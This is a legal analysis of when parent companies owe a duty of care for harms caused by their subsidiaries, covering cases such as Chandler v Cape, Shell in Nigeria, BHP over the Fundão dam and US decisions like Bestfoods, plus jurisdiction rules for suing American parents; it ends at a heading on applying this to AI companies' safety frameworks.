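David Chandler spent about eighteen months between 1959 and 1962 loading bricks outdoors at a site in Uxbridge, west of London. His employer, Cape Products, also made asbestos board there in a factory with open sides, and the dust drifted to where he worked. About fifty years later he developed asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. Cape Products no longer existed and its insurance did not cover the disease, so he sued its parent company, Cape.

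Chandler won at trial in April 2011, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Cape's appeal a year later. In *Chandler v Cape Plc*, Lady Justice Arden (2012) described the case as one of the first in which an employee had established at trial that his employer's parent was liable to him. The evidence was thin. The only witness to testify was an 89-year-old doctor who had joined Cape Products twelve years after Chandler left, and the rest of the evidence was mainly documents such as old board minutes and a company history.

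These documents did not show Cape running the whole subsidiary. Cape had installed the asbestos plant in the factory and appointed a manager to run it "as a branch of Cape", but in 1956 it decided to sell the business to the subsidiary, Cape Products. From then on, Cape Products owned its assets and dealt with its own customers. Cape still approved an increase in the subsidiary's asbestos production, shared its technical knowledge, and always had at least one of its directors on the subsidiary's board.

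Cape in effect accepted that Cape Products had failed in its duty to Chandler, and the trial judge found that Cape had been well aware of the failure. The dispute was over whether Cape had a duty of its own. Arden "emphatically" rejected any suggestion that the court was piercing the corporate veil, as Corporate Law and Governance's *parent company owed duty of care to subsidiary company employee* (2012) records. She held that Cape had assumed responsibility for the safety of its subsidiary's workers, and said that a parent may do so where:

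1. the two companies' businesses are the same in a relevant respect;
2. the parent has, or ought to have, superior knowledge of some relevant aspect of health and safety in the industry;
3. the parent knows, or should know, that the subsidiary's system of work is unsafe; and
4. the parent realises, or should realise, that the subsidiary or its workers will depend on it to protect them with that knowledge.

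Arden did not offer these four indicators as a checklist, although lawyers came to treat them as one. According to the digest of the case in New Law Journal's *Negligence* (2012), she said only that the circumstances in which a parent may be responsible "included" a situation with these features. In *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs confirmed that the indicators are only examples. A parent can therefore owe a duty even if it knows no more than its subsidiary, for instance because it has taken over the dangerous work itself.

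Group policy played a small part in the case. According to the minutes, Cape's board set up a separate administration for the asbestos business "in accordance with company policy", and Cape Products mixed a type of asbestos fibre into its products "in accordance with agreed group policy". These policies on management and manufacturing helped Chandler because they suggested that Cape Products did not decide such matters alone, but his case did not depend on an error in them.

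Arden also said that a claimant need not show that the parent regularly intervened in the subsidiary's health and safety policies. Intervening in its trading operations, such as production and funding, could be enough. *Chandler* is therefore authority that a parent may owe a duty concerning safety without having written a safety policy, but it is not authority on whether writing a bad policy would be enough to create that duty.

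### Shell's parent and the leak detection system

Four Nigerian farmers and Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental organisation, sued SPDC and Shell's parent companies in the Netherlands over leaks near three villages between 2004 and 2007. At one of them, Oruma, oil leaked from an 8-millimetre hole in a buried pipeline in June 2005 and bubbled up out of the ground. Investigators estimated that 400 barrels had escaped. SPDC received a report of the leak on 26 June and closed the hole on 7 July, first with a wooden plug and then with a clamp.

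A district court dismissed the Oruma claims in 2013, but the Hague Court of Appeal (2021) reconsidered almost the whole dispute under Nigerian law and reached a different result. Under Nigeria's Oil Pipelines Act 1956, the company licensed to operate a pipeline must pay for damage from a leak even if it was not careless. SPDC could avoid liability by proving sabotage beyond reasonable doubt, according to the court's summary, *Shell Nigeria liable for oil spills in Nigeria* (2021). SPDC failed to do this for Oruma and for Goi, another of the villages, although the investigators at Oruma had thought that somebody had drilled the hole in the pipeline.

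The farmers could not make the parent companies pay for the same damage. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *International parent company responsibility*, the court found no Nigerian precedent on parent companies, so it drew on *Vedanta*. It reasoned that the parent companies could not have breached a duty of care because SPDC had not been negligent in allowing the leaks, a reading of *Vedanta* that van Dam criticises. SPDC had to pay because a statute imposed strict liability on licence holders, and the parent companies did not hold the licence.

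The court held that the parent, Royal Dutch Shell (RDS), had breached a duty of care over leak detection. It found that SPDC would have shut off the Oruma pipeline sooner if it had had a system to alert it to escaping oil. The court ordered both companies to ensure that the pipeline was equipped with one (van Dam, 2021, *Shell liable for oil spills in Niger Delta*).

RDS could owe this duty without having to compensate the farmers for the 2005 leak because the court assessed the two claims on the facts at different dates. Compensation depended on events in 2005, and RDS became the group's parent on 20 July of that year, after SPDC had closed the leak. The order depended on the circumstances when the court gave judgment in 2021.

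The judges looked at how Shell managed its group, and also asked specifically whether the parent was involved in leak detection. This second question is narrower than whether RDS controlled SPDC, and Lord Hamblen took the same approach in *Okpabi* two weeks later. As evidence on the parent's involvement, the judges considered one of Shell's engineering standards alongside its bonus policy and a witness's statement.

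An English court need not follow a Dutch court's view of Nigerian law, and the Dutch judges started from the *Caparo* test, which the UK Supreme Court soon rejected for these claims. Even so, the case is a rare example of a court ordering a parent company to deal with a particular danger at its subsidiary. In December 2022 Shell agreed to pay €15 million for the benefit of the affected communities, without admitting liability.

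### The Fundão dam and the claims against BHP

On 5 November 2015, the Fundão dam in south-east Brazil collapsed and released more than 40 million cubic metres of iron ore tailings. The tailings killed 19 people, destroyed the village of Bento Rodrigues, and flowed more than 600 kilometres down the River Doce to the Atlantic.

Samarco, a Brazilian company, owned and operated the dam. Half its shares belonged to Vale, another mining group, and half to BHP Brasil, a holding company that had no employees in 2012. BHP's two parent companies, one English and one Australian, were above BHP Brasil in the group. They had the same directors and ran the group as a single business. More than 600,000 claimants, including individuals, businesses, churches and local authorities, sued both parents in England.

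Mrs Justice O'Farrell (2025), in *Município de Mariana v BHP*, decided the case after a trial that lasted from October 2024 to March 2025. Brazilian law governed it, and the claimants argued that BHP was liable on three grounds:

- Brazil's Environmental Law makes anyone "directly or indirectly responsible" for a polluting activity pay for the damage, whether or not they were at fault.
- Article 186 of the Civil Code covers harm that a person causes by a negligent act or omission.
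- Brazil's Corporate Law prohibits controlling shareholders from abusing their power.

The claimants won on the first two grounds. They lost on the third because O'Farrell accepted expert evidence that the Corporate Law protects the company and its shareholders, not outsiders.

### How far BHP controlled Samarco

Both sides agreed that holding and using a controlling shareholder's powers did not by itself make BHP liable. BHP said it had done nothing more. O'Farrell replied that a shareholder that votes only on strategy, dividends and officers' pay is unlikely to be responsible for what the company does, but one that uses its powers to direct detailed operations may be.

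The judge found that BHP had been involved in Samarco at every level. BHP and Vale chose Samarco's entire board, and BHP's iron ore managers met before board meetings to settle their position on the agenda. BHP employees also sat on Samarco's committees. BHP's team in Brazil sent Samarco monthly spreadsheets with deadlines for work on areas such as costs, production and risk.

Samarco's board formally decided whether to expand by building a third pellet plant, but BHP's appointees to that board could not vote for it until BHP's own board agreed. BHP's board approved its $589 million share of the cost on 19 October 2005, and Samarco's board approved the project the next day.

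BHP classified Samarco internally as an "independent joint venture". O'Farrell gave the label no weight because Samarco had not operated at arm's length in practice. BHP's 50 per cent shareholding did not protect it either, because BHP and Vale had exercised control together. Shell relies on its own joint venture in Nigeria. The BHP findings suggest that a joint venture is a weak defence if the documents show the parent taking part in decisions.

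### The part played by BHP's group-wide standards

BHP had mandatory standards called Group Level Documents. The one on risk, GLD 0.17, required each business to list its material risks and draw a "bowtie" for each, a diagram linking the possible causes of an accident to its consequences, with the controls on either side. The business then calculated two figures. The maximum foreseeable loss was the plausible worst case if none of the controls worked. The residual risk rating was a severity score multiplied by a likelihood score, assuming the controls worked reasonably well. For example, a severity of 300 and a likelihood of 0.3 would give a rating of 90, high enough for the risk to count as material.

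Samarco did not have to follow these standards, but in practice it adopted them from 2008. Until 2013, BHP's iron ore division checked Samarco's own risk reports at a high level and copied them into its register. That year BHP introduced software that required a named BHP employee to own every material risk and every important control. Sérgio Fernandes, BHP's senior iron ore manager in Brazil, became the owner of the risk that the dam would fail. His colleague Guilherme Ferreira owned five of the controls, including the dam's design, its monitoring and the emergency plans. They had to assess these regularly, and they entered BHP's own ratings rather than simply Samarco's.

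BHP said that this was an internal exercise to measure how much its investment might lose, and that Samarco's engineers remained responsible for the dam. The argument is reasonable up to a point, since an investor can list the ways a company it part-owns might cost it money without becoming responsible for that company's safety.

But BHP also audited Samarco, which had no internal audit team and relied on its shareholders for that work. BHP's auditors inspected the site, rated what they found, had Samarco commit to a date for each repair, and later checked that the repairs were done. BHP trained Samarco's staff to assess risks, too. O'Farrell concluded that BHP had assumed responsibility for assessing and controlling Samarco's risks from at least 2013. In *Unilever*, by contrast, the parent asked only for confirmation that its subsidiary had a plan.

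The judge described BHP's risk framework as "careful, comprehensive and effective" but said it was "not properly implemented" at this dam. BHP was at fault for how its people carried out the policy, not for the policy itself. In English terms, this resembles Route 3 rather than Route 2.

The claimants might have had some grounds to criticise the standard itself. In November 2011 an independent board of engineers warned Samarco that the bowtie method was not suited to dams, where the causes of failure are rarely simple and failure is very unlikely but catastrophic. BHP's standard used the same method. In 2012 a BHP safety manager reported that several of the group's businesses seemed to be understating their dam risks, but thought the group did not need a specific standard for tailings dams. O'Farrell did not base liability on either point, and BHP also used another form of analysis that the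 engineers preferred. No court has therefore yet had to decide whether a flawed group standard is enough for liability.

### What the audits missed and what BHP knew

The dam was safe only if its outer part, built on sand, stayed drained. Samarco had to keep a 200-metre-wide beach of sand between the wall and the slimes, a fine waste that holds water. In late 2012 it moved a section of the wall inwards, over ground containing slimes, because a drainage tunnel underneath was too weak to bear the load. Nobody prepared a proper design for this change, known as the Setback. If enough of the waste became saturated, it could liquefy and suddenly flow like a liquid.

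BHP's managers received information about all of this. Slides for Samarco's board, on which BHP executives sat, put the beach at 176 metres in December 2013 and 130 metres a year later. Ferreira and Fernandes received the independent engineers' reports, which recorded that the engineers had not been given a design for the Setback, and later described water seeping through the dam and cracks in its slope. From 2012, Samarco's risk analyses called for a study of whether the waste could liquefy. The study never got beyond its initial phase, but Ferreira kept marking the relevant control as a "pass".

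The audits did not correct this. In 2013 BHP's auditors wrote that the beach was wide enough. They made four moderately serious findings about the condition of Samarco's installations. Two of the auditors thought the overall rating should be red, but the final rating was amber. When a senior audit manager asked why, a colleague replied that they had chosen amber to avoid distracting managers who were dealing with a recent death, rather than on its merits.

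Estimates of how many people a collapse might kill also fell without a good explanation, from 100 in a Samarco assessment from 2009 or 2010 to 10 in documents from 2011. By August 2012, BHP's risk committee was using 5.

Peter Beaven, BHP's former chief financial officer and one of its own witnesses, accepted that senior management would have insisted on repairs if the 2013 audit had reported the missing Setback design, the lack of measuring instruments and the narrow beach. This evidence was especially damaging because it showed that BHP had the power to get the dam fixed.

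O'Farrell held that by August 2014 BHP knew or should have known that the dam's drainage was inadequate, that its slope had become unstable, and that nobody had credibly studied whether it might liquefy. BHP pointed to stability certificates from an outside engineering firm. She found that BHP could not rely on them because the firm had assumed in its calculations that the waste was drained, when it was visibly saturated. She concluded that BHP had been negligent in failing to act on the engineers' recommendations and in causing Samarco to keep raising the dam.

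### Why the BHP judgment does not establish a Vedanta duty

An English judge found BHP, an English parent company, liable for a dam collapse at a Brazilian company it part-owned. The law firm Linklaters' *English court finds BHP liable for Brazilian dam collapse* describes the judgment as "applying Brazilian law to Brazilian facts", so the case should not be treated as a full trial of the claim in *Vedanta*.

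The finding of strict liability gives the least help to a claimant in England. Under Brazil's Environmental Law, the claimants had to show that BHP was directly or indirectly responsible for the activity, but not that it owed them a duty of care or was careless. O'Farrell took account of BHP's investment in Samarco and the money BHP made from it. In *Vedanta*, Lord Briggs required the parent to be involved in managing the activity, and profiting from a subsidiary does not meet that requirement.

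The finding of fault is closer to English law. The experts disagreed about when a failure to act creates liability in Brazilian law. O'Farrell preferred the view that a duty may arise because the defendant created a risk or assumed responsibility for it, even if no statute or contract imposes one. In one of the Brazilian cases she relied on, the organiser of a motor rally was liable for not sending his ambulances to a crash. In another, a farmer had put a wire fence across a road without a warning sign, and a motorcyclist rode into it and died. An English court might well reach the same results.

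Article 186, however, begins from a general principle that nobody may harm others, whereas an English claimant must first establish a duty owed to people like her. Brazilian law also tests causation differently, by looking for the "direct and immediate" cause. English courts treat foreign law as a matter of fact, as Lord Justice Fraser (2026) noted in *Municipio de Mariana & Ors v BHP Group (UK) Ltd & Anor* when BHP tried to appeal. O'Farrell learned the content of Brazilian law from expert witnesses, and her conclusions about Article 186 are therefore not a precedent on the English law of negligence.

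Her factual findings are more useful. If English law had governed the case, the claimants would probably have had a strong argument that BHP owed them a duty, based on its part in operational decisions under Route 1 and its training, audits and monitoring under Route 3. The judgment also helps future claimants decide which documents to ask for, such as the list of employees who owned each risk and the drafts of audit reports.

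### BHP's failed appeal and the damages trial

BHP complained that O'Farrell had failed to engage with its case on as many as 14 points. All were questions of fact, because they concerned Brazilian law or the evidence, and appeal courts rarely overrule a trial judge on such questions. Fraser and Lord Justice Lewison refused permission to appeal on 6 May 2026, so the findings on liability stand. Fraser had rejected the claims against Shell in 2017 as a High Court judge.

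Nobody has yet won damages in the case. The next trial, on the amount of compensation and other outstanding issues, will run from the second part of 2027 into 2028. By January 2026, the two sides had together spent more than £300 million on legal costs.

### Other English trials and the claims still pending

Few other English trials have tested duties of this kind. One was *Thompson v Renwick*, which the parent won on appeal.

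In *Rihan v Ernst & Young Global Ltd* (2020), the High Court found that companies coordinating the accountancy firm's international network owed a duty to a partner in Dubai. Amjad Rihan had led an audit of a gold refiner and objected to how his superiors wanted to report its failings. He lost his career after making his concerns public, and the judge awarded him $10.8 million. The case shows that an English court may impose a duty on companies above the local firm that took part in the decisions. But Rihan had dealt with those companies directly and had lost earnings, so his position was very different from that of villagers whose water has been polluted.

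The Ogale and Bille communities' claims against Shell could be the first to test the reasoning in *Vedanta* at a trial about harm to people living near a subsidiary's operations. They have moved slowly since the Supreme Court allowed them to continue in 2021. In June 2025 Mrs Justice May ruled on several preliminary issues of Nigerian law. She held that a new claim in trespass may arise each day that oil remains on a claimant's land, which makes it harder for Shell to argue that the communities sued too late. She did not rule on what Shell's parent company had done.

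The High Court gave a further ruling, about Shell's witnesses, in September 2026, and the main trial should take place in 2027. The BHP trial suggests that cross-examining those witnesses could greatly affect the outcome. Several of the most damaging findings against BHP came from the evidence of its own managers, who agreed in the witness box that the company's risk assessments had missed things they should have caught.

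| Case | Law and result | Part played by group policies | Part played by control or involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chandler v Cape* (2012) | English law. Parent liable to its subsidiary's worker. | Policies on manufacturing helped to show that the subsidiary did not decide alone. The case did not depend on an error in them. | Cape took part in production decisions and knew about the unsafe system of work. |
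| *Thompson v Renwick* (2014) | English law. Finding of a duty reversed on appeal. | None. | A director running the depot and a shared brand were not enough. |
| The Hague Court of Appeal on Oruma (2021) | Nigerian law. Parent ordered to ensure leak detection, but not liable for the oil damage. | The court considered an engineering standard and a bonus policy as evidence of involvement. | The court asked about the parent's involvement in leak detection in particular. |
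| *Município de Mariana v BHP* (2025) | Brazilian law. Parents liable both without fault and for negligence. | The risk standard was sound but BHP's staff applied it badly. Their work under it helped to show responsibility and knowledge. | BHP and Vale together controlled Samarco, down to operational detail. |

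## American law, and when English law would apply to an American parent

The parents in those cases were European or Australian companies, but most developers of frontier AI have American parents. Someone injured by an American group's AI system might sue in the United States. If they sued in England, the court would first have to decide whether it could hear the claim against the parent and which country's law applied.

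The United States has no single rule on parent companies. Negligence is mostly state law, so a parent may owe a duty in Illinois that it would not owe in Texas. Federal statutes add their own rules, and the best-known American decision on parent companies concerns one of those statutes.

### Bestfoods and the polluted chemical plant

In *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998, the federal government wanted to recover the cost of cleaning up a chemical plant. The subsidiary that had run the plant, Ott Chemical, no longer existed, so the government sued its parent, CPC International. Under CERCLA, a 1980 statute, anyone who "operated" a facility when hazardous waste was disposed of there must pay for the clean-up, even if they were not careless. The parties disputed whether CPC had operated Ott's plant.

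Lower courts had been divided on such cases for years. According to Hopkins (1999), some held parents liable for being generally involved in the subsidiary's business, while others required grounds for piercing the corporate veil. The trial judge in *United States v. Bestfoods* held CPC liable mainly because it had chosen Ott's directors and filled its senior posts with CPC officials. Another CPC official had helped shape Ott's environmental policy.

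The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning because the judge had looked at CPC's relationship with Ott instead of its relationship with the plant. A parent is directly liable as an operator if it manages, directs or conducts operations specifically related to the leakage or disposal of hazardous waste, or decisions about complying with environmental regulations. Choosing the whole board of a chemical company does not make a parent the operator of its plant, but having the parent's own engineer tell the staff which lagoon to pump the waste into probably does. Lord Hamblen made a similar distinction in *Okpabi* between controlling a company and managing the activity that caused the harm.

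People often hold posts in both the parent and the subsidiary. When they act for the subsidiary, American judges presume that they are wearing their "subsidiary hat", meaning that they are acting on its behalf and not the parent's. The presumption weakens as their conduct departs from normal corporate behaviour, and it is weakest where an act plainly harms the subsidiary but benefits the parent. In English law, the rule in *Thompson v Renwick* on directors nominated by a shareholder gives parents similar protection.

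When an employee of the parent has no post at the subsidiary, the court asks whether his actions at the plant were "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight". The law firm Reed Smith (1998) quotes the court's examples of normal oversight, which include monitoring the subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget, and the "articulation of general policies and procedures". The last example is the sharpest contrast with *Vedanta*, in which Lord Briggs found no reliable principle that would stop group policies from creating a duty. An American parent can cite the US Supreme Court to argue that writing general policies is an ordinary part of being a shareholder.

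The Supreme Court did not finally decide whether CPC was liable. It sent the case back because a CPC employee with no post at Ott had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic risks. Cannon and Michaels (2003) report in *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* that a later ruling on the same facts found CPC's environmental oversight consistent with a parent's normal role. That outcome suggests a parent's specialists can do a good deal before the parent counts as operating the plant. Hopkins complains that the Supreme Court never properly defined which activities amount to operating a plant.

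*Bestfoods* interprets the word "operate" in a hazardous waste statute, so it does not decide when a parent is negligent. State courts have still borrowed from it in negligence cases.

### Section 324A and its three alternative conditions

The nearest American negligence rule is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and academics, writes the Restatements to summarise judge-made law. They are not binding until a court adopts them, but many courts have adopted section 324A or followed its reasoning. To succeed under it, an injured person must prove that:

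1. the defendant undertook to provide services to somebody else, whether or not for payment;
2. it should have recognised that the services were necessary to protect a third person or that person's property;
3. it failed to take reasonable care in carrying out the undertaking; and
4. the third person suffered physical harm as a result.

At least one of three further conditions must also be met:

- (a) the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of harm;
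- (b) the defendant had undertaken to perform a duty that the other party owed to the third person; or
- (c) the harm occurred because the other party or the third person relied on the undertaking.

Suppose a parent agrees to inspect its subsidiary's gas tanks, and its inspector carelessly passes a cracked tank, which bursts and injures a visitor. The visitor satisfies condition (a) if the inspector's report led the subsidiary's staff to fill the tank to a higher pressure. He satisfies (b) if the parent had taken over the subsidiary's duty to keep visitors safe from the tanks. He satisfies (c) if the subsidiary had cancelled its inspections because it relied on the parent's. But if the staff had already found the crack and decided to keep using the tank, he may satisfy none of them.

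Under condition (c), the visitor need not have known about the parent's inspections, because the subsidiary's reliance is enough. English judges have left this point open for Route 4. However, the rule covers only physical harm, so it would not help a business that lost money while the site was closed.

### Muniz and Johnson

Two federal appeals courts applied these principles to parents' safety programmes in 1984, with opposite results. In the First Circuit's *Muniz v. National Can Corp*, Pedro Cardona Muniz said that lead fumes had poisoned him at a factory in Puerto Rico between 1971 and 1974. The parent, National Can, owned 80 per cent of the voting shares in his employer, issued general safety guidelines and helped with safety when local managers asked.

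The court held that National Can owed Muniz no duty. In its manual, National Can told managers to "maintain safe conditions in those areas under their jurisdiction" but did not deal specifically with lead, and it intended the local managers to put the manual into practice. The subsidiary also had not cut back its own precautions in reliance on its parent. Muniz later found memoranda in which the subsidiary's president wrote to National Can about correcting breaches of safety regulations. The court thought these showed only that National Can was concerned about the factory and in touch with its managers.

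In *Johnson v. Abbe Engineering Company* (1984), the Fifth Circuit upheld a jury's award of $755,544 against AMF to two employees of its wholly owned subsidiary, Tuboscope. An explosion had severely burned the two men, Herbert Johnson and Michael Jenkins, while they were pouring flammable solvents into a large grinding machine. They had followed the prescribed procedure.

AMF argued that it had never inspected the grinder, but the court held that inspecting the whole plant was enough to create a duty. AMF's safety manager had walked through that part of the plant several times during a safety "audit of the entire complex", and he knew that the workers were using explosive solvents. He expected Tuboscope to follow his directives, and the plant manager testified that he relied on AMF's safety staff and followed all their recommendations. The jury could therefore find that AMF had lulled Tuboscope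 into a false sense of security, which satisfied condition (c).

The two parents differed mainly in what they did at the site. National Can sent general advice and waited for requests, while AMF inspected the plant and told its managers what to do. In English terms, AMF's conduct resembles Route 3. The First Circuit contrasted *Muniz* with the earlier *Heinrich v. Goodyear* (1982), in which the parent had given direct guidance on the chemicals that injured the worker. A parent that advises on a particular danger is therefore more exposed to liability under American law than one that issues a general manual.

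The courts also differed on whether it matters why a parent runs a safety programme. The First Circuit agreed that a parent's conduct does not prove a duty if it was meant solely or primarily to serve the parent's own purposes. The Fifth Circuit rejected AMF's argument that it had to be acting for the sole benefit of Tuboscope or its workers. Most safety audits protect both the workers and the parent's investment, so a parent in BHP's position would prefer the First Circuit's approach in *Muniz*.

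Both claimants were employees, as in most American cases of this kind. Under workers' compensation laws, injured workers usually receive fixed benefits but cannot sue their employer, so the parent is an obvious target. The First Circuit was reluctant to find that the parent owed a duty, partly because an employer cannot delegate its own duty to keep the workplace safe. That reason is weaker when a subsidiary's product injures a member of the public.

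### Group standards that a parent did not enforce

A fire in Louisiana raised the question of whether a parent must enforce a technical standard it has written for its whole group. In April 1994 an oxygen valve caught fire at a plant in Plaquemine, killing the plant manager and badly burning two other workers. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the French company Air Liquide. Ten years earlier, the parent had issued Technical Instruction 84, which set "minimum requirements" (in the English translation) for oxygen pipelines throughout the group. The instruction called for protective walls around some valves, but the plant had no such walls.

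The jury found that the parent had assumed a duty for safety at the plant. It put 80 per cent of the fault on the parent and awarded almost $40 million in compensation and $120 million in punitive damages. The Louisiana Supreme Court overturned the verdict in *Joseph Bujol, III, et al. v. Entergy Services, Inc., et al* (2004). It said that courts should look at the scope of the parent's involvement, the extent of its authority and its intent. Air Liquide's witnesses had testified that the instruction was only a recommendation and that each subsidiary was responsible for its own safety. The parent had not carried out technical safety audits of the plant. One witness said that "minimum requirements" was a mistranslation of a French phrase meaning a minimum rule or guide.

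On rehearing, the Louisiana Supreme Court reached the same result, holding that the verdict could not stand even with the usual deference to the jury's findings. An English judge might well have agreed after a trial. The workers mainly complained that the parent had failed to enforce a sound rule, so they would have struggled under Route 2, and the parent had taken few of the active steps that Route 3 requires.

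Active steps by a parent may not be enough in Texas. In *Lippert Components, Inc. v. Quinton Williams* (Texas Court of Appeals, 2025), Williams, a temporary worker, was unloading sheets of glass from a cart without brakes when some of them fell and cut through the arteries in his arm. Lippert's subsidiary Kinro ran the factory, but Lippert had issued a safety manual to all its divisions and audited the factory every quarter. One of Lippert's managers agreed at trial that the company had undertaken to make sure that each division operated safely. The jury put 95 per cent of the responsibility on Lippert, and the trial judge awarded Williams about $1.5 million.

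The appeal court reversed the judgment. Under Texas law, Williams had to show that Lippert controlled, or had the right to control, the specific aspect of safety that led to his injury. Lippert's safety manager said he could only recommend changes, while Kinro decided whether to fit brakes. The court also held that a negligent undertaking claim requires a positive act, and that Lippert's failure to recommend brakes was an omission.

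The court distinguished *Johnson* on the ground that Lippert's involvement had not concerned the carts. This distinction is weak, because the inspections in *Johnson* covered the whole plant rather than the grinder in particular. The safety manager's evidence about his limited authority is not entirely convincing either, as he could have taken a serious problem to Lippert's chief executive.

*Little v. Delta Steel* (2013), another Texas appeal, illustrates the further involvement by a parent company that a worker there may need to prove. A steel plate fell from an electromagnetic crane and killed a worker. The parent company had required his employer to hire an independent company to inspect its cranes, and the parent could order a faulty crane out of service. The court held that the parent had taken on a duty to the worker.

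### Budget cuts at the Clark refinery

A parent can also affect safety by deciding how much its subsidiary may spend. In *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a March 1995 fire at a Blue Island oil refinery that killed two mechanics during their lunch break. Other employees had tried to replace a valve without making sure that the flammable material in the pipe was depressurized. The mechanics' widows said that these employees were not trained for the job. They blamed Clark USA, the refinery company's parent, for demanding budget cuts that it knew would reduce training and maintenance.

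The court held that even a bad budget does not by itself make a parent liable. The parent must also specifically direct an activity, or authorise how the subsidiary carries it out, in a way that overrides the subsidiary's own discretion and interests, and the injury must be foreseeable. A parent is therefore probably not liable for telling its subsidiary to spend 10 per cent less, but it may be liable for telling the subsidiary to use untrained staff to replace valves.

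Much depended on Paul Melnuk, who was both president of Clark USA and chief executive of the refinery company. A Clark USA board paper from the month before the fire described a "survival mode" strategy of lower spending to rebuild the parent's cash reserve to $200 million. The widows also relied on a memorandum that Melnuk wrote on Clark USA letterhead, although he wrote it the month after the fire. He said he had been acting for the refinery company. There was evidence that he knew the cuts would come largely from training and repairs and were compromising safety.

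The judges decided only that there should be a trial, including on which "hat" Melnuk had been wearing, and did not find Clark USA liable. They had more evidence than the UK Supreme Court had in *Okpabi*, because the parties in *Forsythe* had already exchanged documents and questioned witnesses.

Courts in Texas and California had rejected similar claims about budgets. In the Californian case, *Waste Management v. Superior Court* (2004), the claimants said the parent's tight budget had stopped its subsidiary from repairing or replacing rubbish trucks. The court held that mismanaging a subsidiary's budget does not oblige a parent to protect the subsidiary's employees. But it accepted that a parent may be liable for its own direct participation, so the two decisions differ less than their results suggest.

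California has also accepted section 324A. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical over toxicology research it had done for Dow Corning, a company it part-owned. The California Supreme Court ruled for Dow Chemical because the risk to the women was unforeseeable when the company did the research. A parent that gives its subsidiary safety advice about a product already in public use would find it harder to use that defence.

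### How the American rules compare with the four routes

Route 4 has no clear American counterpart. Under section 324A, a parent is liable only if it actually undertakes a service, and the Texas court in *Lippert* treated a general commitment to safety as insufficient. A public statement might still help show what the parent undertook, or that its subsidiary relied on it. American courts can also hold a company liable for someone who appears to be its agent, but the injured person must usually have relied on that appearance. None of this clearly covers a parent that claimed to supervise its subsidiaries, did not, and misled nobody who could have prevented the harm.

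| Route in *Okpabi* | Nearest American rule | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taking over or sharing management | *Bestfoods* on operating a facility, and direct participation in *Forsythe* | American courts presume that people with two posts act for the subsidiary. |
| 2. Defective advice or policies | Section 324A, if the parent advised on a particular danger and the subsidiary relied on it | General policies count as normal oversight by a parent. |
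| 3. Active steps to implement policies | Section 324A, as in *Johnson* and *Little* | Texas courts require control over the specific aspect of safety that caused the injury. |
| 4. Holding out | No clear counterpart | A statement alone is not an undertaking. |

### When an English court can hear a claim against an American parent

The EU rule that stopped English courts from declining the claim against Vedanta does not apply to claims begun since the end of 2020, when the Brexit transition period ended. An English parent can now ask the court to stop the case if it shows that another country is clearly the more appropriate place to hear it. The claimant may still keep the case in England by showing a real risk of not obtaining justice in the other country. The Zambian villagers showed such a risk, so they would probably have kept their case in England under the new rules.

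Brexit made less difference to American parents, because the EU rule protected claims against companies domiciled in a member state. An American parent with no office in England falls under England's own rules, and a claimant normally needs the court's permission to serve the claim on it abroad. The claimant must show three things:

- The claim raises a serious issue to be tried, which is in substance the test that the claimants passed in *Okpabi*.
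- There is a good arguable case that the claim fits one of the "gateways" listed in the court rules.
- England is clearly the appropriate place to try it.

Under one gateway, a claimant can sue a foreign defendant for negligence if the claimant suffered damage in England. In *FS Cairo v Brownlie* (2021), the UK Supreme Court interpreted "damage" broadly. Lady Brownlie had been injured in a car crash in Egypt that killed her husband. A majority held that she could rely on the pain and losses she continued to suffer after returning to England. A claimant can also use the "necessary or proper party" gateway. Deka Chambers' *Vedanta Resources Plc & Another v Lungowe & Others* (2019) explains that the villagers in *Vedanta* used it to bring in the Zambian company.

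Judges decide whether England is the appropriate place by following the House of Lords' decision in *Spiliada* (1986). They look for the court where the case can most suitably be tried in the interests of all the parties and the ends of justice, considering factors such as where the witnesses are and which law applies.

### Which country's law applies

A court that agrees to hear a claim may still have to apply foreign law, as O'Farrell did in the BHP case. English courts decide which law applies mainly under Rome II, an EU regulation that the UK kept in its domestic law after Brexit. For negligence, the general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the parent wrote its safety policy or where the injured person later suffered indirect losses. Under this rule, Egyptian law applied to Lady Brownlie's claim, although she could sue in England.

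There are exceptions. If the claimant and the defendant live or are based in the same country, its law usually applies. The court may also apply the law of a country with which the wrong is "manifestly more closely connected". For dangerous products, special rules start with the law of the country where the injured person lives, if the product was marketed there.

Rome II's general rule covers a claim that the parent breached its own duty. Rome II does not cover a shareholder's liability, as a shareholder, for the company's debts, so an attempt to pierce the corporate veil could fall under a different country's law.

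### An injury in Manchester

Suppose a London company writes the software that steers robots in a Manchester warehouse. Its parent in California sets the group's testing standards, and the parent's engineers must approve each new version. After one update, a robot crushes the leg of an electrician who is repairing the lights. He has no contract with either company.

The electrician can serve his claim on the London company at its registered office, but he cannot treat that office as the parent's, because *Adams v Cape* established that a parent is not present in a country merely because its subsidiary is there. Unless the parent has its own place of business in England, he needs permission to serve it in California.

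The claimant has an arguable case under Route 1 because he can allege that the parent's engineers approved the faulty update. The judge would refuse permission if the claimant could allege only that the parent owned the London company. He can easily satisfy the gateway requirement because he was injured in Manchester.

A judge would probably decide that the case belongs in England, because the accident, the electrician, his doctors and the London company are all there, although the parent might argue that its engineers and their records are in California. If the electrician had to sue the parent separately in California, the two courts might also disagree about whether the update was safe. That risk would still count in his favour, although Deka Chambers notes that Lord Briggs no longer regarded the risk of conflicting judgments as a "trump card" where claimants could sue both companies abroad.

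English law would almost certainly apply, because he was hurt in England. The parent could not rely on *Bestfoods* to argue that its general policies are exempt, or on *Lippert* to argue that it had no duty unless it controlled the specific aspect of safety involved. It could still ask the court to take account of Californian safety rules when judging its conduct, because Rome II allows this where appropriate.

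If he won, he might still have to enforce the judgment in California. A court there would not retry the accident, but the parent could argue that the English court lacked jurisdiction over the company by Californian standards.

If the same robot had injured a Texan in a Dallas warehouse, Texas would be the natural place for the trial, and even an English court would normally apply Texas law. He would then have to address *Lippert*. He would have a reasonable case if the parent's engineers had approved the update that made the robot dangerous, but probably not if the parent had only issued a safety manual and recommended improvements.

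## Applying the four routes to AI companies' safety frameworks

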